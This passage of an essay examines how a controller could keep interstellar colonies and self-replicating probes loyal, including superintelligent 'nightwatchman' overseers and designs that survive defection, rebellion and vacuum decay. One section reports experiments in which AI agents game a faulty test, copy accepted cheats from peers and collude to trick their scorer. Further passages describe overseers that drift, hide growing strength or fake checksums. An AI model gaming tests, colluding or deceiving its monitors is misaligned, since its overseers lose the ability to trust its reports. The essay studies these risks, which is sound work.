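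Hanson returned to the subject in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). He thinks a central government could prevent the race if, for a million years, nearly all colonists had the same personality and worked hard to stop their neighbours, descendants and future selves from changing. The crucial period begins when competitive colonisation becomes possible. As long as the economy near Earth is growing and innovating rapidly, later and richer expeditions can overrun any deviant colonists. Once growth slows and everybody has the same technology, colonists with a head start keep it, and the centre's threats stop working. A controller therefore has to prevent the race early.

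The later version also discusses colonists who stay behind in more detail. Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth, so the first settlers can keep it. A frontier colony might leave a few people behind when it launches its seeds. This uses so few resources that selection works only weakly against it, yet those few could eventually fill the whole region. Their preferences would be somewhat arbitrary, because the colonisation race did not select for them. Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years, and he doesn't present any of this as a confident forecast.

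### Colonists who postpone their goals

In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation could compete to expand and still get what it wanted. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. The Locusts care only about spreading as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, but they can first spread at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies.

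Shulman estimated how much this plan would slow them down. Any probe that can settle a star system has to carry an AI, astronomical data and a vast library of technology. Instructions to do something else later might add one part in a billion to the data, and the data may be a small part of the probe, so he suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is negligible beside the effects of meteorites and uneven distances between stars. The instructions could also tell the probe to obey orders sent later from behind the frontier, instead of describing the goal, which would suit a controller that hasn't yet decided what to do with the stars.

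In an infinite universe, any speed penalty would eventually be too much, because the faster civilisation would surround the slower one. But the expansion of the universe leaves only a finite region within reach, so the competition to expand must end. Shulman added that digital copying gives selection far less variation to act on than biological reproduction does, because it uses redundancy and error correction. The reason to burn resources for speed also weakens as unclaimed stars run out, so the Eudaimonians could stop before they had burned the last ones.

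Hanson largely agreed in the comments. He wrote that a civilisation that controls much of the initial frontier can end up with much of whatever the race leaves unburned, provided it first competes as aggressively as everyone else. But he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

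He is right that a probe won't get bored. But his answer assumes that designers can give a probe a goal that lasts for billions of years, and a postponed goal is unusually hard to check. Until the race ends, a Eudaimonian probe and a Locust probe behave almost identically, so a probe's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it has lost its goal. Selection wouldn't preserve the goal either, so only accurate copying would protect it. Cave fish have lost their eyes partly because a damaged eye is no disadvantage in the dark, and damage to a postponed goal is no disadvantage to a probe during the race.

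### How large a penalty matters

One part in a trillion is a guess about a very small amount of data, so it is useful to know how wrong Shulman could be. Suppose the two civilisations start at the same moment, 10 light-years apart, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. In directions that lead away from its rival, the slower civilisation has a head start of at most 10 light-years, and it does well if it loses much less than that over the whole race. The table gives the slower civilisation's share of everything within ten billion light-years if the faster one can fly past its colonies and refuel on the way. The table ignores the expansion of space.

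| Speed penalty | Distance lost over ten billion light-years | Slower civilisation's share |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | almost exactly half |
| One in ten billion | 1 light-year | 46% |
| One in a billion | 10 light-years | 12.5% |
| One in a hundred million | 100 light-years | about 0.01% |

Shulman's conclusion would still hold if his estimate were a hundred times too low, but not if it were ten thousand times too low. The slower civilisation is probably more secure than this suggests, because if chance alone puts one side a thousand light-years ahead in some directions, a penalty of 100 light-years won't decide who wins there.

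The slower colonies could also refuse to let anyone refuel. This case matters more to a singleton, whose first deviator would appear on a frontier where every other colony was loyal. The deviator would then have to spread sideways along the frontier as it advanced. If the frontier moves at speed v and the deviator at V, it can keep level with the frontier and, by Pythagoras, also move sideways at

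√(V² − v²)

A deviator that is 0.1% faster than the loyal colonies can move sideways at about 4.5% of the frontier's speed. If it appears 1,000 light-years from home, it will hold about 12% of the frontier by the time the frontier is ten billion light-years out. If it is 1% faster, it will hold about 83%. If it is faster by only one part in a trillion, it will hold less than a billionth.

Instructions for later therefore don't slow a colony enough to matter, but many of the other ways to keep a delegate useful and loyal do. In the earlier example, where a generation took 300 years, a colony that sets aside a tenth of its machinery for telescopes needs an extra year and a half to build the same number of seeds. That half-percent delay is enough to lose about half the frontier to that single deviator. A colony that waits twenty years for permission before each launch would lose all of it.

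The controller could avoid this by sending its loyal colonies out at the highest sustainable speed, since no deviator could then overtake them. But those colonies would burn the resources it was trying to save. The controller wouldn't need to send them out that fast if it could enforce a ban on racing.

### Copying errors in self-replicating probes

Selection among a singleton's colonies can start only if some deviate, and astronomers have argued since the 1980s about how often copying would cause this. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that an advanced alien civilisation would send out probes that copy themselves, and that their absence from our solar system suggests there is no such civilisation. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that no prudent civilisation would build such probes, because a mutation might lead them to wipe out their makers or to reproduce until they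 had turned all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. Ellery (2022) writes in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the debate had no clear winner.

Tipler admitted that mutation was a danger, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design a probe so that a faulty copy never starts working. Wiley (2011) agrees with him in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, and thinks a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum is a number calculated from the probe's data that almost always changes if the data change.

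Wiley also compares the danger to cancer. Probes need about 100 billion replications to visit every star in the galaxy, while a human body goes through about ten thousand trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, or 100,000 times as many. Since many people never get cancer, he expects the risk for the whole galaxy to be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk, even without good engineering. This assumes that a probe is no more likely than a cell to go wrong when it replicates, but a probe's factory could be much less reliable than a cell's machinery. A tumour also normally dies with the patient, while a faulty probe could keep spreading indefinitely if no loyal probes were close enough to stop it.

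Safeguards can also fail. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that cells with irreparable damage often destroy themselves, but this sometimes fails and leads to cancer. They expect mutation to keep producing probes that prey on others. A probe might be designed to spare its own kind, but if the same part of its program controls both this restraint and what it consumes, one mutation could affect both. Wiley argues that predators couldn't stop the expansion, because the frontier probes are already leaving at full speed and the predators also have to stop to reproduce. His argument doesn't protect a controller's older colonies, which cannot move away.

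*To evolve or not to evolve*, a paper on self-replicating machines for the Moon, proposes several independent safeguards. The machines would have fixed neural networks so that they couldn't learn, no way to message each other, and error-correcting codes to prevent evolution. They would also depend on materials that people could withhold. This last safeguard wouldn't work at another star, where a probe has to find its own materials.

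Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, recommends combining error correction with a limit on the number of generations, like the limit on how often normal human cells can divide. The limit stops a harmless line of probes from replicating forever, but any probe that loses it gains an enormous advantage, because its descendants will keep spreading after all the others have stopped. The controller would therefore still rely on error correction to preserve the limit.

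Computer viruses are one real case of copying without much evolution. They have copied themselves for decades, and *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) mentions their apparent inability to evolve as a challenge to the idea that anything that replicates will evolve.

Hardware errors can accumulate across generations of probes even if the software is perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers factories that build factories. A slightly inaccurate machine makes a slightly worse one, and the decline can continue until nothing works, even though the blueprint is unchanged. In his toy model, each probe works 95% as well as its parent, and a probe that falls to 10% of the original standard can no longer reproduce. With stars 5 light-years apart, the line dies out after 45 generations, at most 225 light-years from home. Its expansion also slows,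 with the first 100 light-years taking 29,000 years and the next 100 taking 114,000.

Kowald accepts that engineers could stop copying errors from building up, since living cells copy accurately enough for their errors to level off. But he argues that nobody would bother, because builders with finite lives want results soon and extra accuracy would slow replication. A controller that plans to rule for a billion years, however, has good reason to accept slower replication for the sake of accuracy. Selection might also favour accuracy. If some probes happen to copy themselves more accurately and pass this on, only their descendants will get past 225 light-years. The errors Kowald describes would also mostly produce broken delegates rather than disloyal ones.

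### Selection inside a singleton

A 2026 forum essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues more broadly that even a ruler without rivals is subject to selection. It disputes the idea that a superintelligence could keep any goal indefinitely, however trivial. An AI that wants paperclips has to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changes, and has to prevent its self-improvements from changing the goal. Rivals that only want more intelligence and power don't have to do this work. The essay therefore predicts that competition will produce minds that value intelligence for its own sake, though not minds that are kind to humans.

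The essay argues that even a singleton, which has no competitors, has to detect new threats, repair itself and police its descendants, all of which are very hard problems. In the comments, the author cited historical empires as evidence, including Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire. Each was the highest authority in a smaller world, and none escaped selection. The British Empire helped to produce the Industrial Revolution, then stagnated and dissolved, and its parts went on competing. The author expects that an agency ruling everything it could ever reach will likewise either keep becoming more intelligent or break up, with selection resuming among the pieces.

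The empires are weak evidence that selection will change the goals of a lone agency. Rome had Persia on its border, Spain conquered the Aztecs, and Britain fought two world wars against other great powers, so none of them was a singleton. They also had to replace all their officials every few decades with people who had ideas of their own, and they could not store a goal and check it against a copy. Their history does show that it is hard to keep people obedient over long distances, which is a good reason for a controller to worry.

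A singleton may well have to become more intelligent to survive, but one that builds telescopes can do that and still want telescopes. If a singleton fails to solve its problems, it will collapse, but its goals will be replaced only if something with different goals takes over. Selection can act among its colonies, where how much a goal handicaps a colony depends on when the colony pursues it. An earlier forum post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, argues that an AI that didn't spend resources on useless paperclips would displace the others, become the only AI and then split into competitors. But the others are at a large disadvantage only if they make paperclips during the competition. The post compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which will eventually fall and never right itself. A colony that regularly compares its goals with an original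 and repairs any difference is more like a pencil that somebody keeps setting upright.

The 2026 essay concedes that its view would be much less comforting if a singleton fixed a simple goal before selection could act. A controller that starts out alone would have the chance to do this. One reader also doubted that selection would favour intelligence, since ants are very successful without much of it, and a swarm of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might beat a few clever ones. If so, the colonies that replaced the controller's might be far less intelligent than the controller.

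How long selection continues depends on whether colonies can take stars from each other. If defence needs as few resources as Hanson assumes, colonies nearly stop founding new ones once every reachable star has an owner, and a loyal colony can survive indefinitely beside a deviant one. If attack needs fewer resources than defence, the colonies that devote the most to weapons will keep spreading by taking stars from the rest.

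## Stationing overseers and containing a rebel

A ban on racing works only if someone enforces it at every star where a colony might launch a ship. Enforcers sent from the centre arrive only after the full response time, and by then a fast-growing rebel may be too strong for them.

### Policing from the centre

The philosopher Émile P. Torres doubts that anyone could solve this problem. In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), a Nautilus article, Torres borrows Thomas Hobbes's argument that people who cannot trust each other need a ruler with a monopoly on force. Without one, even peaceful neighbours arm themselves, because neither can be sure that the other's weapons are only for defence. Torres expects colonists to trust each other even less than we do, because settlers on different worlds will evolve and modify themselves into separate species, and some may doubt that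 the others can feel pain.

A ruler is of little use, though, if its police take too long to arrive. A ship travelling at a quarter of light speed would take about eighty years to reach the star Gliese 581, which is 20.4 light-years away, and the centre would wait another twenty to hear that it had arrived. Torres thinks threats of retaliation would also fail, because a victim among billions of civilisations might not know who had attacked it, and any civilisation that feared an attack would have a reason to strike first.

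The astronomer Milan Ćirković disagreed with most of this in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He points out that delays of minutes or hours within the solar system hardly matter, and he compares delays of years or decades to those that ancient empires lived with. In his view, only delays of millennia or more would have the effects that Torres fears. He also objects on moral grounds that people on Earth will become more diverse too, so treating diversity as a cause of war would justify repression at home. He thinks attempts to impose uniformity have caused far more suffering than diversity has, and he suggests in a footnote that every realistic singleton may be repugnant for this reason.

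*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that reconstructs Torres's argument, questions whether distant colonies would fall into Hobbes's trap, which needs people who compete for the same things and can threaten each other. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and it is hard to see why they would care what neighbours 200 light-years away were doing.

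But a singleton would care, because it has goals for that colony whether or not the colony attacks anyone. Torres's point about the police is therefore a more serious problem for a controller than the prediction of war. The point applies only to police who have to travel, and a controller could station them in the colony from the start.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026 the research group Forethought proposed this in detail in *A nightwatchman on every probe*. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a short universal code. Colonists would have to respect property rights, and they could not do anything that might destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Otherwise they could govern themselves as they liked. The title alludes to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which does nothing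 except protect people and their property and enforce contracts.

Forethought argues that only local justice can be swift enough, and cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the length of a voyage from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Ćirković's comparison looks generous by that standard, because a message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long. People would have to live 17 times as long for the delay to matter as little.

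The nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage in its colony. To do so, it would have to monitor industrial growth and make sure any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere with it. It would also audit the colony's computers and other resources closely enough to catch forbidden uses. Forethought adds, more tentatively, that the nightwatchman might collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as defence against aliens.

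Every probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so overseers would spread as far as settlement did. The nightwatchman would also stop launches that broke the rules against racing. Forethought would exempt slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves. But the first probe able to win a race for territory would need an overseer at launch, because one sent later might never catch up, or might be too weak when it did.

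Colonists could also ask the nightwatchman to enforce contracts between stars. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computers that produce pleasure, which Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values. In return, Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. Earl cannot tell from a distance what Andy's computers are doing. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for about two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could check Andy's computers from the first day.

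A controller would benefit in the same way. The impatient governor would betray a centre a century away for five weeks' reward, but she would want more than sixteen years' reward if an overseer could remove her at once. The overseer could also enforce the cap on her discretion.

The code would change only on the instructions of a legitimate authority. For example, everyone might vote to add a prohibition, or a scientist might discover a new way to destroy the universe and tell every nightwatchman what to look for. A colony 10,000 light-years from where the votes were counted would learn the result at least 20,000 years after voting, and the most distant settlements would eventually stop receiving messages at all. Forethought also warns that rogue actors could rewrite a code that is too easy to change, while one that is too hard to change would preserve its writers' mistakes.

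Forethought took the idea from AI 2040, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The nonprofit AI Futures Project published the plan in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A supplement to it suggests in passing that every probe sent to settle another star might carry a "nightwatchman ASI". This nightwatchman would have a smaller job than Forethought's, stopping colonies from sending probes to seize others' resources.

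Even this job depends on who owns what when the overseers leave. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a forum post, objects that the plan would turn the distribution of wealth before advanced AI into permanent rights over galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass, though one rich by today's standards. On Earth, revolutions, taxes and lost paperwork have tended to wear down old claims, but a perfectly reliable overseer would prevent all three.

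### Limits on what anyone may own

The previous year, Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, had listed what a government would need to prevent disasters that could destroy a whole galactic civilisation. It would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would need to know every route to disaster, detect anyone taking one and be able to stop them. It would also have to absorb or cooperate with any aliens it met. Stone remarked that several of these requirements basically describe God.

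A reader called Birk answered in *Probability of s-risk* with a design much like the nightwatchman. A superintelligence would send identical copies of itself with every settlement mission, and neither argument nor new evidence could change their values. Stone replied that the post had originally described something similar, which was dropped because its implications for liberalism were too unpleasant.

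In a later post, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone considered limiting what each civilisation may own. Causing some disasters might take as much energy as a star produces, or far more. If only a central enforcer may own that much, nobody else can cause such disasters, and the enforcer is automatically strong enough to stop anybody who exceeds the limit.

The controller would then have to decide where to keep the enforcer's forces. Spreading them out lets them respond quickly but may leave them too weak in any one place, while keeping them together makes them strong but far away. Civilisations might also get around a limit on energy by pooling their resources. If a disaster takes the energy of one star and ten civilisations might join forces, each can safely have less than a tenth of a star's energy. Otherwise the enforcer has to supervise every alliance, which brings back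 much of the surveillance that the limit was meant to avoid. The limit also wouldn't prevent disasters that need little energy, such as one caused by a small weapon that copies itself.

Stone considered having no enforcer and relying on civilisations to act together against anyone who broke the limit. But among billions of civilisations, a few will probably decide from time to time that the limit is foolish and combine their resources.

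The post also includes Jacob Watts's idea of a monitor built into every civilisation's infrastructure. It would look only for signs of a few forbidden projects, delete everything else it saw and have no power except to raise the alarm. If it went wrong, it would be much less dangerous than a nightwatchman. But somebody nearby has to be willing and able to respond to the alarm, and there may be no such person in a colony whose rulers are building a forbidden weapon themselves.

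### Who keeps the overseer loyal

An overseer is a delegate too, so it could defect, drift or make mistakes like any other. It is also the strongest agent in its star system, so a disloyal overseer is worse than a disloyal governor. The controller still has to trust an agent it cannot reach, but that agent now has a much narrower job.

An overseer that only has to stop unauthorised launches should be easier to keep to its goals than a governor. A governor has to found cities, settle quarrels and cope with surprises, so it must keep learning, and its goals may drift as it does. The overseer could work from a short list of rules that never changes. Read-only memory and frequent resets, which would leave a governor unable to do its job, might hinder an overseer very little.

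The overseer cannot be as simple as its rules, however, because it has to enforce them against colonists who may spend thousands of years looking for a way around them. It has to understand a newly invented engine that looks like a power station, and notice in time if the colonists build a mind cleverer than itself. It will eventually fall behind if it cannot learn, but learning might also lead it to reinterpret its rules.

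An overseer needs more judgment to enforce some rules than others. It can check with a telescope whether a ship has left the star system, but suffering is harder to recognise. According to a comment on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum post announcing the plan, the space supplement acknowledges that advanced AI might have to think hard to work out what a ban on torture covers, partly because nobody has settled which experiences count as negative. An overseer that enforces such a ban needs a theory of which minds can suffer, and two overseers with slightly different theories could reach opposite verdicts on the same colony. A controller that wants loyal overseers therefore has a strong reason to give them only rules about physical events, even if it also cares about other things.

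Forethought supports nightwatchmen, but would probably oppose them without strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow code. It points out that a government today could turn surveillance meant for terrorists against its political opponents, but it thinks designers will probably be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified jobs. A proof might guarantee that no colonist can alter the overseer's rules, but it is much harder to see how anyone could guarantee that the overseer will recognise every disguised weapon or never mistake a harmless laboratory for a dangerous one.

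The overseers would also have to be extremely reliable. Forethought asks for so few failures that the expected number, across all civilisations and the whole future, is much less than one. Birk estimates that our galaxy has at least ten billion star systems worth settling. To expect no more than one failure in a hundred such galaxies, each overseer would need at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing over its entire life, and testing alone could not establish a rate that low.

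Forethought suggests that the overseers need not last forever. They could switch themselves off once settlers have reached every available star and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. This would limit how long anybody lived under surveillance, but it would also leave the inhabitants of each galaxy free to mistreat one another. Rebels could wait for the shutdown, although by then they could harm only their own galaxy.

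### One design or many

If every overseer runs the same program, a single flaw could disable all of them or turn all of them into tyrants at once. Forethought proposes using several very different designs that enforce the same rules, but notes that each extra design increases the chance that at least one is flawed.

Suppose the controller divides the colonies equally among ten designs, each of which independently has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw.

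| | One design everywhere | Ten independent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one design has the flaw | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that every design has it | 1% | one in a hundred billion billion |
| Expected share of colonies with a flawed overseer | 1% | 1% |

The expected share is the same, so the choice depends on how far the damage spreads. If a flawed overseer can ruin only its own colony, ten designs are much better, since the singleton will almost certainly keep most of its territory. But if one unguarded colony can destroy everything, the singleton's chance of destruction is 9.6% with ten designs and 1% with one.

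The controller might do better to put three overseers of different designs in every colony and require two to agree before anything important happens. The probability that at least two of the three designs are flawed would be only about 0.03%. Each overseer would need enough power to help restrain one of the others, but not enough to defeat the other two together. That balance would be hard to maintain for millions of years, especially if one overseer were secretly getting stronger.

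Using different designs, like taking a majority vote among copies, protects only against independent failures. Designers who learned from the same textbooks will probably make some of the same mistakes. Ten separate teams would also each have less time and money, so each design might have more than a 1% chance of being flawed.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even agents without a shared flaw may fail together if they copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Most of the agents worked on programming problems with one wrong test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. Instead of honestly failing the test or reporting it, an agent could cheat by writing code that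 returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Vaid found that only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, while the file was still empty, so nobody had to plant the first cheat. Vaid traced the first-round cheating to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

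Catching cheats did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in every network always cheated. The share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but was 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so in these networks the cheating did not carry over to a new task.

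Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested copied accepted cheats to some degree, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This supports using several overseer designs, since a colony whose overseer doesn't copy its neighbours could stop a bad habit from spreading. But a controller might not know in advance which design would resist copying. In another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates far more often than an OpenAI model did.

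The experiments involved only programming tasks, mostly with a single model, and an agent stuck on an impossible problem has an unusual temptation to cheat. Overseers light-years apart would also exchange far fewer messages than agents that share a file. But agents can misbehave together outside such experiments too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents in separate test environments had worked together for days on tricking the program that scored them.

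Vaid's results bear on what overseers should tell each other. Forethought wants news of any new way to destroy the universe to reach every nightwatchman, but a wavering one might learn the method from it. The timing of a warning also matters. When honest agents posted a warning about a cheat that carried no label, 20% of agents went on to cheat. When the same warning followed a cheat that the system had accepted, 82% did. A rebel's announcement of its success travels as fast as any warning, and the rebel can send it first, so its nearest neighbours would hear from it years before they heard from a distant centre, unless a loyal local overseer had already warned them.

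### Whether a rebellion stays local

Sooner or later an overseer will fail, and a colony will rebel. In the exchange about *Rogue ASI Can't Stay Aligned to Itself*, one side expected a single rebellion to threaten the whole singleton, not just one star system. They argued that fighting a rebel creates more rebels, because the war takes resources away from discipline at home. Colonies that would otherwise have stayed loyal may then rebel too, and the war could spread from star to star.

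Containing a rebel depends largely on whether attack or defence is stronger. Suppose that every star system has a force of 1, that a rebel has ten loyal neighbours, and that an attacker needs three times the defender's force to win. The rebel cannot conquer any of them. If each neighbour sends 40% of its force, their combined force of 4 can retake the rebel's system, and each keeps enough at home to hold off a counterattack.

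If an attacker needs twenty times the defender's force, the rebel can't conquer its neighbours, but they can't conquer it either, since all ten together have only ten times its force. The singleton permanently loses that star system but nothing else. If an attacker needs only half the defender's force, either side can defeat the other, so whoever strikes first has a large advantage. That will usually be the rebel, because it knows about the rebellion before anyone else. A neighbour 4 light-years away would have four years' warning of a fleet travelling at half light speed, but only about two weeks' warning at 99% of light speed.

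Ćirković thinks defenders have an overwhelming advantage in war between stars. An invader has to carry everything it needs across light-years to fight an enemy that knows the ground and can concentrate its forces. Desperate defenders could also destroy whatever the invader had come for, apart from the star itself, and the invader could usually take undefended stars instead. In the 2025 post, Stone predicted that attack would win because destruction has always been easier than protection, noting that nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to build. By 2026 Stone thought that basic physics favoured defence, though it was hard to say by how much.

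One such consideration is the difficulty of aiming. An attacker who fires a beam at a target 10 light-years away sees the target as it was ten years ago, and the beam takes another ten years to arrive. In those 20 years, a space habitat that accelerates in an unpredictable direction at a ten-millionth of Earth's gravity could end up about 200 million kilometres from where the attacker expected it, which is farther than the Earth is from the Sun. Planets cannot dodge like this, so a colony that expects a war has good reason to move its people and factories off them.

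Even a rebel that conquers nobody can expand into empty space. If colonies are about 10 light-years apart, the rebel's neighbors stay loyal, and everybody advances at the same speed, the rebel gets only the wedge of space directly behind it as seen from home. A colony that rebels 1,000 light-years from home would get about one part in 125,000 of the space beyond that distance. If it rebelled when the frontier was only 10 light-years from home, it would get about 8% of the space beyond. The first few colonies therefore need the most reliable overseers, although designers would have the least experience building overseers when those colonies set out.

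How much the singleton loses also depends on what the rebel does with its territory. Birk observes that a galaxy with 10,000 hellish star systems, ten million heavenly ones and ten billion ordinary good ones would still be good overall, if one simply adds up the happiness and suffering. A controller that thinks this way can tolerate a few failures. But if it regards any hellish star system as intolerable, it would want to intervene, and strong defences would make that harder.

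### Harms that nobody can contain

Some physicists have speculated that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a sufficiently violent event might tip a small region into a lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. This is called vacuum decay. Neighbours could not see it coming or stop it with an army.

Nobody knows whether it could happen. Stone put the chance that it is physically possible at 50%, and Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that even the most advanced technology could trigger it deliberately. Ćirković calls the idea pure speculation. He also dismisses the idea of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, since scattering the Milky Way's stars would take the energy of more than 3,000 suns converted entirely into radiation. That rules out destroying a galaxy by brute force,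 but not by a process that needs only a small push to start and then spreads by itself.

Ćirković's reassurance relies partly on a standard from risk analysis, under which a man-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk that we cannot avoid. He puts this at about one in a hundred million a year, the traditional figure for an asteroid that would wipe us out. For a single planet this seems reasonable. It works out to one in a million per century. But if N colonies each have an independent chance p of starting a disaster that destroys everyone, the chance that at least one does so is

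1 − (1 − p)^N

| Settled star systems | Chance of disaster per century, at one in a million each |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A risk that one planet could sensibly ignore would therefore probably destroy a civilisation of a million star systems within a century. Stone quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that a civilisation of 100 billion systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. It could keep its total risk below 1% a century only if each system's risk were below one in ten trillion.

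Stone concludes that a disaster is practically certain if one is possible, because any chance above zero adds up over enough time. This is true only if the chance stays roughly constant. If a civilisation has a 1% chance of disaster in its first century and halves that chance each century after, the total never exceeds 2%. The expansion of the universe also limits the damage, since even a disaster that spreads at light speed can never reach galaxies beyond the event horizon.

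Colonies might also be less independent than the formula assumes. Stone accepts that the danger would largely disappear if advanced civilisations tended to agree on not destroying the universe. A controller could create that agreement by giving every colony the same overseer. If that overseer worked, it would work nearly everywhere, and the main risk would be a single flaw in its design instead of a million separate accidents. But a million different populations would be looking for its weaknesses, so the risk would still rise as settlement grew.

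A controller that takes vacuum decay seriously therefore has reason to choose one extremely well-tested design, or the same three designs in every colony, while a controller that fears only ordinary rebellion should choose many designs. The controller will not know for certain which kind of universe it lives in, so Forethought suggests delaying expansion until science is nearly complete and the overseers' designers know what they have to prevent. Stone would also consider harvesting distant stars with machines and keeping people in virtual worlds where they could not affect the outside. They could not then start a disaster, but they would have to trust whoever ran the machines.

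### When separated branches meet

Updates reach colonies at different times or never, so two branches of a civilisation that have been apart for a million years may have different rules when they meet, even if every overseer has worked perfectly. Birk would give the overseers a protocol for coordinating across such gaps. Finnveden and colleagues similarly recommend deciding before anyone leaves how disagreements will be settled.

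The procedure could be simple for prohibitions. If one branch has banned a type of particle accelerator as too dangerous and the other doesn't know of the danger, both can observe the ban until they have compared their evidence. This fails when one branch requires what the other forbids, for example if one insists that every digital mind have a backup and the other treats copying a mind as a crime.

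Claims to territory need a different rule, because each branch may have lawfully granted the same star to its own settlers. If the procedure honours the earlier claim, it has to specify whose clock is used to date the claims, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first.

Each branch also needs to know whether the other's overseers are still loyal. An overseer could send a checksum of its program by radio, but a corrupted one could send the original program's checksum, which it would probably have kept. The branches would therefore have to exchange inspectors, and they would need to agree before separating what an inspector may open. Inspection is harder if the branches' overseers have different designs, because an inspector that can examine its own design in detail may understand little about another. Until the inspections are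 over, each branch could keep its own territory and treat the other's ships like any probe that arrives without an overseer.
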